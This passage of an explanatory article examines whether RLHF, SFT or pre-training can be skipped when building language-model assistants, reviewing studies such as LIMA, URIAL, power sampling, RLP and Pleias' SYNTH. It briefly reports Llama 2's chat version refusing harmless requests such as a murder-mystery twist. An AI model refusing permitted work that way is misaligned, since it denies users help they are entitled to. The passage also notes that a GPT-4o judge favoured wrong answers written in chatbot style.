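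Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of five other models. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, so the choice of examples mattered more than their number.

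In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, fine-tuning on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the model's answers, as graded by ChatGPT. Selecting examples for quality and style raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

The 1,000 examples contained no conversations, and LIMA failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test conversations. The researchers added 30 example conversations and trained the base model again. Failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model to hold a conversation, so the base model must already have had most of that ability.

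Zhou and colleagues never tried RLHF on LIMA, so these results do not show what it would have added. DaVinci003 had a different base model, which may explain part of LIMA's lead. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often led to a weak answer. In a check of 50 answers, 25 were excellent and 6 failed to do what the prompt asked. RLHF could plausibly make weak answers less common, because it makes a model more likely to give the good answers it already gives some of the time.

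LIMA still relied partly on human preferences. For each Stack Exchange question, it used only the top answer, and only if users had voted its score up to at least 10. Thousands of readers had therefore compared answers, though LIMA did not train a reward model on their votes.

### Format and ability

Zhou and colleagues explain their results with the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model which format to use when responding to people.

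The hypothesis says that a few examples can teach a base model the format and tone of an assistant. It also makes the stronger claim that later training has little else to add, so performance should level off after those few examples. LIMA is good evidence for the first claim but weaker evidence for the second, because crowdworkers compared mostly open-ended answers, in which format and tone matter a lot.

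Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the bold claim on tasks with objective scores. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

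If b were 4, doubling the accuracy would take 16 times as many examples. Each additional example improves accuracy less than the one before, but accuracy keeps improving well beyond the first thousand.

The researchers then sorted the mistakes of Llama 3 models on mathematics and multi-step questions into formatting and reasoning errors. Improvements in formatting levelled off after about 100 training examples, as the modest claim predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew, and the total number of mistakes closely tracked the number of reasoning errors.

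They also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o judged which version's answers were better, using the instructions from the LIMA study.

| | LIMA's examples | Examples of the task |
|---|---|---|
| School maths: accuracy | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| School maths: answers GPT-4o preferred | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions: accuracy | 21% | 36% |
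| Multi-step questions: answers GPT-4o preferred | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the version that was usually wrong, apparently because it wrote like a chatbot. High preference ratings are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned everything it needs. RLHF is open to the same problem, since a reward model trained on such judgements would also reward wrong answers written in a chatbot's style.

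In another experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that Llama 3 8B could not have seen in pre-training, and asked two-step questions about them, such as who the father of 2023's most-streamed artist on Spotify was. With the relevant event in the prompt, the base model answered 34% correctly, and a version first fine-tuned on multi-step questions about older facts answered 71% correctly. The fine-tuning had taught the model nothing about the events, so the gain came from better use of the information in the prompt.

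These results suggest that a few examples aren't enough for every task. They don't show that RLHF is necessary, because all the training was SFT. A developer could reasonably respond by writing more examples.

### How much information does adaptation take?

Part of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a measurable quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

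C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of δ on T, given access to θ

Under this definition, a program may contain a prompt, a set of training examples or a small set of additional weights, so all three can be compared by length. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then that short programs can score highly on many difficult tasks when they have access to a pre-trained model. The shortest possible length can't be computed exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit.

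Without adaptation, early checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B and the two OLMo 3 models, taken before mid-training, solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the 32B OLMo model to 72.2%. The program is this short partly because the compression method uses the language model itself to encode the text. At about 150 kilobytes, the score reached 78.4%, and even the largest programs did not improve on that substantially.

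Both sides have a point, because a model can get most of the way to a target score with very little information, but the last gains may take a great deal. Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that the results in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* concern those last gains, and that a sensible version of the hypothesis has to state the target score.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that superficial changes to a base model leave a gap in mathematics and truthfulness, but it counts as superficial only what a model can gain from adapting its output layer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to this definition. They found that such changes need long programs and still give low scores, so this method's failure to close the gap doesn't show that other small changes would fail too.

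Post-trained models still did better than anything the researchers could get from a pre-trained checkpoint. For SmolLM3, the best GSM8K score rose from 58.4% before post-training to 82.8% after it, and the best score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 49.6% to 70.5%. Post-training also made good performance much easier to reach. The pre-trained OLMo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score, while the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes. Some of these gains are probably due to practice, because both models' post-training data included the training problems for these tests. The experiment also measured post-training only as a whole, so it can't separate the effects of preference training and SFT.

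### A prompt with three examples

If a few hundred bytes can have such a large effect, a developer might not need to change the weights at all. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* supports this idea by comparing base models with their finished chat versions, token by token. The chat model first answers a question, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, the base model receives the question and the answer so far, and ranks the possible next tokens. The comparison is based on where the chat model's choice falls in that ranking.

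For Llama 2 7B, the chat model's token was also the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic or cautious words, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". Words that carried facts were usually top-ranked by the base model too. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

The percentages make the two models look more alike than they are in use, because at every position the base model is continuing text that the chat model wrote rather than its own. In a 200-token answer, its most likely token would differ from the chat model's at about 45 positions, and a single different token can change the rest of the answer. An answer that begins with "Sorry" may share nothing with one that begins with "Sure". But the result does suggest that a good start can bring a base model's answer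 much closer to a chat model's.

The researchers built a prompt on this principle and called it URIAL. It is 1,011 tokens long and describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three questions with sample answers. A typical answer restates the question in a friendly way, gives a numbered list and ends with a short summary. The prompt is much shorter than Anthropic's fourteen conversations, and it stays the same for every request, so a server can process it once and reuse the result.

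GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5. The table gives the scores for helpfulness.

| Base model | Plain template | URIAL | Developer's own chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.05 | 4.22 | 4.10 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.57 | 4.36 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.70 | 4.72 | 4.50 |

On this measure, the prompt beat SFT for Mistral and SFT with RLHF for Llama 2. Part of the gap for Llama 2 arose because its chat version was so cautious that it refused harmless requests, such as one for a twist in a murder mystery. The URIAL paper doesn't recommend the prompt as a general replacement for SFT and RLHF, and notes that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need training.

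### Stronger models and second turns

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* repeated the comparison on more base models, including GPT-4's, which OpenAI let the researchers use. They used MT-Bench and reported separate scores for the first reply and the reply to a follow-up request.

| Model | First reply, URIAL | First reply, chat version | Second reply, URIAL | Second reply, chat version |
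|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL still scored higher than the chat versions on first replies for the first two models, both of which its creators had tested. It scored at least a point lower for the other three. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the prompted 70B model's first-reply score hardly changed, while the chat version's rose by 1.6 points. URIAL's early success may therefore be partly due to the weakness of the chat models it was compared with. A stronger base model did not solve the problem, since prompted GPT-4 had the lowest second-reply score in the table.

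Some of URIAL's benefit came from how the program picked tokens. With no examples, the base Mistral 7B v0.2 model scored 6.61 on first replies when the program always picked the most likely token after penalizing repetition. URIAL raised this only to 7.00. The base model did much worse at higher temperatures, which make unlikely tokens more common. The chat version hardly changed, because post-training had made good answers likely enough that it still produced them.

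First-reply scores on MT-Bench rose as examples were added to the prompt, then stopped improving somewhere between 10 and 30 examples. Choosing the examples carefully worked better. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding the best of 100 candidates as a fourth example raised the score from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more chosen the same way raised it to 7.81. The chat version scored 8.27. These gains are probably somewhat inflated because MT-Bench was also used to choose the examples. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the prompt with all three additional examples won 8.2% of comparisons, against 7.3% for URIAL alone.

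The model's second replies in a conversation got worse with more examples in the prompt, because every example ended after one answer. Rewriting URIAL's examples as two-turn conversations raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 5.31 to 6.44. Keeping the original examples and adding three two-turn conversations under a separate heading raised it slightly more, to 6.71, which was still a point below the chat version.

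The researchers also used the same examples for SFT. With 3 to 30 examples, prompting gave Llama 3.1 8B better first replies than SFT, which needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt. SFT was consistently better on second replies, even though its examples were also single exchanges. A prompt is therefore a sensible choice for someone with twenty good examples and single questions to answer, but SFT is better for someone with thousands of examples or users who ask follow-up questions.

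Results with newer base models are similar. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested methods including URIAL on SmolLM3 and OLMo 3. Prompts gave the best results only among the very shortest programs, and fine-tuning on a small set of examples did better as the permitted length grew. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a base model of that name, found that mathematics scores change substantially with the quality and length of the examples in the prompt. For hard problems, the model's developers dropped the examples because they can limit how long the model reasons. Without them, the base versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B could solve difficult tasks, though sometimes infrequently. Base models also often made formatting errors, and their results varied a good deal between samples.

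Two turns are an easy test for an assistant. In a long conversation or a task that involves calling tools, each output becomes part of the input for the next step. If a prompted model drifts slightly from the assistant's manner in one reply, that poor reply becomes an example for the next one.

### Drawing better answers from the same model

Another option is to keep the weights and prompt the same and change how answers are sampled. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) suspect that reinforcement learning on checkable answers mostly makes a base model's likelier answers even more likely. If so, one could get the same effect by sampling whole answers from what they call the power distribution, in which the probability of an answer x is proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is its probability under the base model and α is greater than 1.

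Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each next-token choice separately. Suppose an answer can begin with A or B. A has one continuation, and the whole answer has probability 0.4. B has three, each giving a whole answer with probability 0.2, so the model begins with B 60% of the time. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling squares the probabilities of the openings, 0.4 and 0.6, and begins with B 69% of the time. The power distribution squares the probabilities of whole answers, which gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the answer begins with A 57% of the time. It favours an opening that leads to one good answer over an opening that leads to many mediocre ones.

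Sampling exactly from this distribution would require adding up the probabilities of all possible answers. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which works by repeated revision:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random earlier position, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program accepts the new version x′ in place of the old version x with probability min(1, [p(x′)^α q(x|x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′|x)]), where q is the probability of proposing one version from the other.
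4. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block.

With α set to 4, this gave the following results for two Qwen base models. The GRPO versions had trained with checkable rewards on the MATH problems.

| | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, HumanEval (programming) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
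| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HumanEval (programming) | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPQA Diamond (science) | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

Power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the GRPO models had not been trained on. Its samples were also more varied, so several together solved more problems than several from the GRPO model. However, lowering the temperature alone produced 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained for the maths model on MATH500. Much of a base model's apparent lack of ability is noise from sampling at full temperature.

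The program needs extra computing for every answer. Karan and Du estimate that it generates N × T / (4B) times as many tokens as usual, where N is the number of revisions per block, T the length of the answer and B the block size. For their average answer of 679 tokens, that is 10 × 679 / (4 × 192), or 8.84 times as many. By the same formula, an answer of 6,790 tokens would require about 88 times as many. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing once but little per answer, so it uses less in total for a model with many users. Researchers have since proposed faster versions, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty to guide the sampling.

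The results concern reinforcement learning with a checker, which is a different thing from RLHF. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty makes the difference exact. If the reward is the base model's own log-probability, log π_ref, and β is 1/(α − 1), then

π_ref × exp( (α − 1) log π_ref ) = π_ref^α

Power sampling is therefore equivalent to optimising a reward that comes entirely from the base model, with no added information about what people want. Such a reward may be enough in mathematics, where likely answers tend to be correct. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests general helpfulness, power sampling raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 7.05 to only 8.59.

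### What imitation leaves out

SFT brings in information from people, but only about the answers they wrote. During training, the model predicts each token from the example's own text, which is free of mistakes. In use, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. If it makes an error in 1% of steps, 63% of its hundred-step answers contain at least one. Examples can show how to recover from an error only if their writers included that error.

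The loss also doesn't distinguish harmless differences from serious ones. Suppose the example about the moon landing begins "In 1969". Training makes both "In July 1969" and "In 1959" less likely, because neither is what the writer wrote. A person comparing the model's own answers would accept the first and reject the second.

The people who write fine-tuning examples don't know what the model already knows, so they may include facts missing from pre-training. Such examples may teach the model to state things it has no basis for. Raghavendra and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on new facts can encourage a model to make things up, and made-up events remained a major source of errors in their own experiments. In RLHF, raters can mark down an invented fact when the model produces it, if they notice it.

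A model that imitates its examples perfectly also reproduces their average quality. If a fifth of the examples are excellent and the rest adequate, it writes an excellent answer a fifth of the time. If a reward model scores excellent answers 1 point higher and β is 0.5, the best policy under RLHF writes them 65% of the time. Fine-tuning on only the excellent examples would raise that share further, which is one reason LIMA's careful selection worked, but someone has to identify them. Selection also can't produce answers better than the best example available. That limit can matter in practice, since Anthropic's crowdworkers slightly preferred its RLHF model's answers to those of professional writers.

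### Fine-tuning on a model that had RLHF

Many SFT datasets avoid some of these limits because another model, already trained with RLHF, wrote the answers, so they reflect the reward from that training. A student model that imitated this teacher perfectly would give every answer the same probability as the teacher does. It would therefore gain the effect of the preference data without any comparisons or reward model of its own.

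Such a pipeline still depends on RLHF done on another model. Zephyr's SFT conversations came from GPT-3.5, for example, so a developer who stopped after SFT would still have depended on OpenAI's preference training. A prompt can also carry some of RLHF's influence. URIAL's example answers imitate the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, which introduced URIAL, suggests that such models often use lists because of human feedback. URIAL's description of the assistant was adapted from the one for Llama 2's chat version. The additional examples in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* came from SkillMix, a dataset built with the help of models such as GPT-4-Turbo. LIMA is better evidence about doing without RLHF, because people wrote its answers.

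Fine-tuning a student model on text written by a teacher model that has already been through RLHF saves a small team a lot of work, and the student may end up nearly as useful as the teacher. The student also copies the teacher's faults, including any habit that the teacher's reward model scored too highly. Because the student learns from the teacher's text, mistakes that only the student makes go uncorrected unless someone collects judgements of the student's own answers.

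## Can pre-training be skipped or shortened?

Zephyr's developers avoided pre-training by reusing weights that Mistral AI had pre-trained. Training an assistant from random weights on feedback alone is much harder. A less drastic option is to shorten pre-training, or to change its text or objective so that the model needs less training in the later stages.

### Reusing published weights

A team that downloads a base model avoids most of the computation, even in newer pipelines with longer post-training, such as OLMo 3's.

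The team also accepts decisions it didn't make, including the languages and subjects in the training text, the text's cutoff date, any safety filtering and, as with Alibaba's Qwen maths models, the kind of prompt that works best. Few developers publish their training text, so a team usually has to find the gaps by testing, and it can't be sure that the test problems weren't in that text.

More next-token training can fill some of these gaps. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) cites research in which Llama models that had mid-training on structured reasoning data did about as well after reinforcement learning as stronger Qwen models. A developer who does this skips most of pre-training but still runs a late part of it.

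### Learning language from feedback alone

Human feedback can train some systems that have learned no language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. People compared pairs of short clips of the agents' behaviour, and the agents learned from these preferences without access to the true reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach some complex new behaviours.

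This works because even random behaviour gives people something to compare. A simulated robot moving at random sometimes leans in the right direction, and a person can prefer that segment, whereas random text almost never contains anything worth preferring.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and, before any training, gives each one the same probability. Suppose also, generously, that 100 different tokens would be acceptable at every position in a ten-token answer. The chance that a random answer is acceptable throughout is

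(100 / 50,000)¹⁰ = (1 / 500)¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁷

The first acceptable answer would take about 31 billion years on average, even at a billion answers per second. A run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with about 5.3 million answers, would almost certainly not produce one.

A developer could give partial credit, first for one sensible token and then for two. One random token in 500 would be acceptable, so the model would earn some rewards and training could begin. But the people giving the rewards would have to teach the language piece by piece, and comparing two answers gives at most one bit of information. InstructGPT's roughly 330,000 comparisons contain at most about 41 kilobytes, the size of a 7,000-word article, while OLMo 3's pre-training used more than 5 trillion tokens. An existing language model could give the partial credit instead, but that model would itself have needed pre-training.

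*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) reports a similar difficulty in a small experiment without language. Some agents were pre-trained on related tasks, while others started from random weights. Rewards on the new task were so rare that the agents with random weights could not learn it, with or without extra "thinking" actions. Pre-training helped even the agents without those actions.

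### A lower limit on sampling

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, make the role of the base model precise. They count separately how many answers someone has to score and how many the algorithm has to sample from the model. Their measure of coverage compares the best policy under the KL penalty, π*, with the reference model, π_ref:

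C = the largest value of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), over all prompts x and answers y

C is large if the best policy often gives an answer that the reference model almost never gives. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples any algorithm needs is at least of the order of

min( C, exp(R_max / β) )

where R_max is the highest possible reward. A large β, meaning a strong KL penalty, makes the second term smaller.

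In the ten-token example there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, acceptable answers. If the best policy divides its probability evenly among them, each has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The untrained network gives each a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷, so C is about 10²⁷. With a maximum reward of 1 and β at 0.01, the second term is much larger than C, so the limit is C, or about 10²⁷ samples, which agrees with the simpler calculation.

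The number of scored answers doesn't have to grow in this way. Foster and colleagues describe an existing algorithm that deliberately explores unfamiliar answers, and the number of human scores it needs doesn't depend on coverage. Poor coverage still means more computation. Common methods such as PPO learn only from the answers they happen to sample, so in practice poor coverage can increase both the scoring and the computation required.

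The theorem applies to a simplified policy, roughly a language model in which training changes only the last layer. It also assumes that the algorithm finds good answers by sampling and scoring them, so it doesn't apply to SFT on written demonstrations.

Under additional assumptions, exploring one step at a time reduces the required coverage from whole answers to single tokens. In the example, this would lower the ratio from 10²⁷ to 500. However, one of these assumptions is that the value of an unfinished answer is a simple function of features the algorithm already has. A network with random weights is unlikely to provide such features for language, while pre-training is a well-tested way to learn them.

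### Reinforcement learning on pre-training text

In 2025 several groups proposed using reinforcement learning on the kind of text normally used for pre-training. The model writes out some reasoning before it predicts what comes next, and the text supplies the correct answer, so no human labels are needed. But all of these methods start from a model that has already been through ordinary pre-training.

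In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Dong, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft trained a model to reason before predicting the next token. The reward was 1 if the prediction matched the text and ended at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. They used 4,428 competition maths problems with solutions, and a smaller model selected the tokens that were hard to predict. On the hardest group of held-out tokens, the trained model's accuracy was 23.8%, compared with 20.4% for the starting model predicting without reasoning first.

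Despite its name, Reinforcement Pre-Training started from a model that had already gone through both pre-training and SFT. Alibaba had pre-trained the model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and DeepSeek had then fine-tuned it on R1's answers. Dong and colleagues' method raised the model's score on reasoning questions from 51.2 to 56.3, while ordinary next-token training on the same text lowered it to 10.7. The two methods didn't use equal computation, because reasoning before each prediction takes far more. Ordinary training on plain solutions may also have disrupted the model's tendency to reason at length.

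*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents RLPT, a method that trains a model to predict whole sentences instead of single tokens. The model predicts either the next sentence or a missing one. Another language model gives a reward of 1 if the prediction has the same meaning as the real text, and 0 otherwise.

RLPT needs a base model that can already follow instructions somewhat, so Li and colleagues first trained theirs with SFT, which they call a cold start. For Qwen3-4B, the cold start raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, from 30.6 to 77.8, and RLPT raised it to 80.8. On graduate-level science questions, the cold start raised the score from 17.7 to 31.3, and RLPT raised it to 39.4. RLPT's benefit on AIME 2024 fell from 6.6 points to 2.3 after the models with and without RLPT were both trained using reinforcement learning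 with verifiable rewards. These gains are relative to the cold-start model, so they don't show what next-token training could have achieved with the same computation.

### Ordinary training at equal cost

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, did compare their method with ordinary training at equal cost. Their reward depends on how much a piece of reasoning helps to predict the real next token:

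reward = log P(next token | context, reasoning) − log P′(next token | context)

P′ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without the reasoning. If the copy gives the next token a probability of 0.2 and the reasoning raises it to 0.5, the reward is log 2.5, or 0.92. If the reasoning lowers it to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. Even a small improvement therefore gets a positive reward, whereas Dong and colleagues' method gives no reward for a prediction that is close but wrong.

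Qwen3-1.7B-Base started with an average score of 34.2 on mathematics and science tests. Ordinary training on another 6 billion tokens raised it to 38.0, while RLP raised it to 43.4 with the same amount of computation and only 170 million tokens. This is good evidence for using RLP near the end of pre-training. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also tested whether the advantage remained after SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using a slightly different set of scores.

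| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, no extra training | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, ordinary training on the same text | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Nemotron Nano 12B, ordinary pre-training | 42.8 | 65.3 |
| Nemotron Nano 12B, RLP | 61.3 | 68.1 |

After post-training, RLP's lead on the 12B model shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8, so post-training provided much of the same improvement. The 1.7B models in the table saw equal amounts of text, but RLP used more computation, so those results don't show that its advantage would remain after post-training with equal computation. The 12B model had gone through 19.8 trillion tokens of ordinary pre-training before RLP, which used only 250 million, so RLP changed a very small part at the end of pre-training and didn't replace the earlier training.

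In *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether simple SFT could do as well as the methods of Dong and Li. They started from one base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and used two mathematics datasets: 152,000 long chains of reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.2, and 421,000 short solutions without detailed reasoning. They then trained every version with the same reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

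| Training before the final reinforcement learning | Final average on six maths tests |
|---|---|
| SFT on long reasoning only | 59.0 |
| SFT on short solutions, then on long reasoning | 51.7 |
| SFT on long reasoning, then next-token reinforcement learning | 64.2 |
| SFT on long reasoning, then next-sentence reinforcement learning | 63.6 |
| SFT on both collections together | 67.4 |

Both kinds of reinforcement learning on text did better than SFT with long reasoning alone. But mixing the two collections in one SFT stage worked better still, and each reinforcement-learning method used more than 60 times as much computation as SFT on the same short solutions. Adding either method after the mixed SFT didn't improve results further.

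Before the final reinforcement learning stage, the mixed version averaged 27.5 across nine tests, about 20 points below the others, because its training examples had conflicting formats. Reinforcement learning corrected the format, and the mixed version's average rose to 61.1, the highest of all. A developer who looked only at the earlier scores would have picked a different version.

Tang, Fang and colleagues also found that the model trained to predict tokens often settled into short, repetitive reasoning. It could already predict nearly half of the supposedly difficult tokens without any reasoning. The experiment covers one base model and doesn't include RLP, so it doesn't overturn Hatamizadeh and colleagues' result. But it weakens the case for the other two methods, whose developers had not compared them with mixed SFT.

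*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a pipeline that combines the approaches. After ordinary pre-training, the model goes through SFT on text with a teacher's reasoning added, then reinforcement learning that rewards useful reasoning before the next passage.

### What pre-training has to contain

Since these methods all begin late, they don't show how much ordinary pre-training a model needs. Zhang, Neubig and Yue studied this with small models whose training text they fully controlled. The models had 100 million parameters and trained from random weights on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic word problems. An answer counted as correct only if both the reasoning and the result were right.

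In one experiment, pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On these problems, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the first attempt but not the share solved at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128). Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, did raise pass@128 on longer problems. Reinforcement learning could therefore add ability when its training problems were slightly harder than those the model had mastered. This may explain why Yue and colleagues found no such gain on ordinary mathematics, which base models had already seen a lot of.

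Another experiment varied the mix of problems in the pre-training data. Most had one kind of story, while a small share had a second kind and only two operations. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds, with up to 20 operations. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the model failed to transfer its skills to it. At 1%, the model succeeded even on the longest problems. Pre-training therefore needed enough simple examples of the second kind, but no hard ones.

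Zhang and colleagues also tested different ways of dividing a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Using both beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Spending most of the computation on mid-training gave the best first-attempt accuracy on problems just beyond the pre-training range, but the hardest problems benefited from more reinforcement learning. These results may not apply directly to models pre-trained on web text, because the pre-training data in this study consisted of problems with worked solutions.

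A model with less pre-training may also learn more slowly during reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters that were pre-trained on human chess games, then trained with SFT on synthetic reasoning and reinforcement learning on puzzles. Pre-training loss predicted well how the models performed after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The reward also rose faster in models pre-trained on more tokens, roughly in line with the number of tokens. Cutting pre-training short could therefore require more reinforcement learning to reach the same score.

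On some tasks, however, switching early is worthwhile. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) tested a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on whether a string of 50 bits contained an odd number of ones. Switching from next-token prediction to GRPO worked better than next-token prediction alone. The model had still gone through some next-token training first, as had Bansal and colleagues' early checkpoints.

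### Training on questions and answers from the start

A developer can also include SFT material in pre-training. The French company Pleias did this with SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. The documentation for *Baguettotron*, a 321-million-parameter Pleias model trained on SYNTH, describes it as "natively trained for instructions with thinking traces". According to *It's All Training* (2026), Pleias' paper on the method, the company trains its models from random weights in a single stage, with no separate SFT or reinforcement learning.

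That single stage is still pre-training, but Pleias changed the text so that the stage also serves as SFT. For example, about a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or an uncertain answer, so that the model doesn't learn to answer everything confidently.

SYNTH also depends on models that other developers pre-trained. Pleias started from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles and fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3-12B-base to write questions about them. Another model, fine-tuned on answers from a leading language model, wrote the reasoning and answers. Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B helped with the arithmetic. The number of tokens used to train a model on SYNTH therefore doesn't include most of the training needed to produce the data.

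The first announcement, Pleias' *SYNTH* (2025), described Baguettotron as the best in its class on major tests, with 10 to 50 times less data than models that performed similarly or worse. In the later paper's more modest comparison, a 594-million-parameter version scored 4.7 points below Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points below it on open-ended ones. The paper gives the reduction in training tokens as 10 to 140 times in its summary but 80 to 700 times in its results. It reports that the models do much worse on tests of broad web knowledge, as one would expect from such a narrow set of sources.

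In *It's All Training*, Pleias tested the effect of the data by training two more models with the same design, one on English Wikipedia and the other on educational web documents. Neither could give valid multiple-choice answers without further training, so Pleias fine-tuned both on about 100 million tokens of conversations and test questions. The SYNTH model still led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones.

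This is good evidence that small models can learn the assistant format during pre-training. It is weaker evidence that a single stage is better than two, because the SYNTH model was trained on far more answers written by stronger models, along with their reasoning. Fine-tuning the web models on part of SYNTH would have been a fairer test. Pleias also added articles on law, medicine and chemistry after finding gaps through its own evaluations, which may have helped on some of the final tests.

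These scores all come from Pleias. The European Open Source AI Index, an outside project that assesses how open AI models are, confirmed that Baguettotron's weights and data were available but found no training code or peer-reviewed paper. The index didn't test the model's performance.

Earlier models trained mainly on synthetic textbooks had mixed success. *It's All Training* recounts that Microsoft's Phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, matched the scores of much larger models, but later Phi models used selected web text again. Pleias attributes the earlier approach's weakness to overly uniform text, so it varies the type, difficulty, style and language of its questions.

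A model for a narrow task may not need to train on general text. *ZeroHero* (2026) describes agents with up to 50 million parameters that start from random weights. A larger language model first performs the task, and the small agent learns to imitate its successful attempts. The agent then begins reinforcement learning in the same environment. Imitation saves the agent from having to find its first usable behaviour by chance, but it relies on a larger model that someone else has already trained.

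## What happens to safety when a stage is skipped?

Most experiments that skip a stage score the finished model on mathematics, programming or chat. A model can do well on these and still help someone plan a robbery, because the scores don't depend on refusing anything. Safety tests use requests that a good assistant should refuse, and conversations in which people try to lead the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming). They should also include harmless requests, since otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

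### A prompt with no refusals in it

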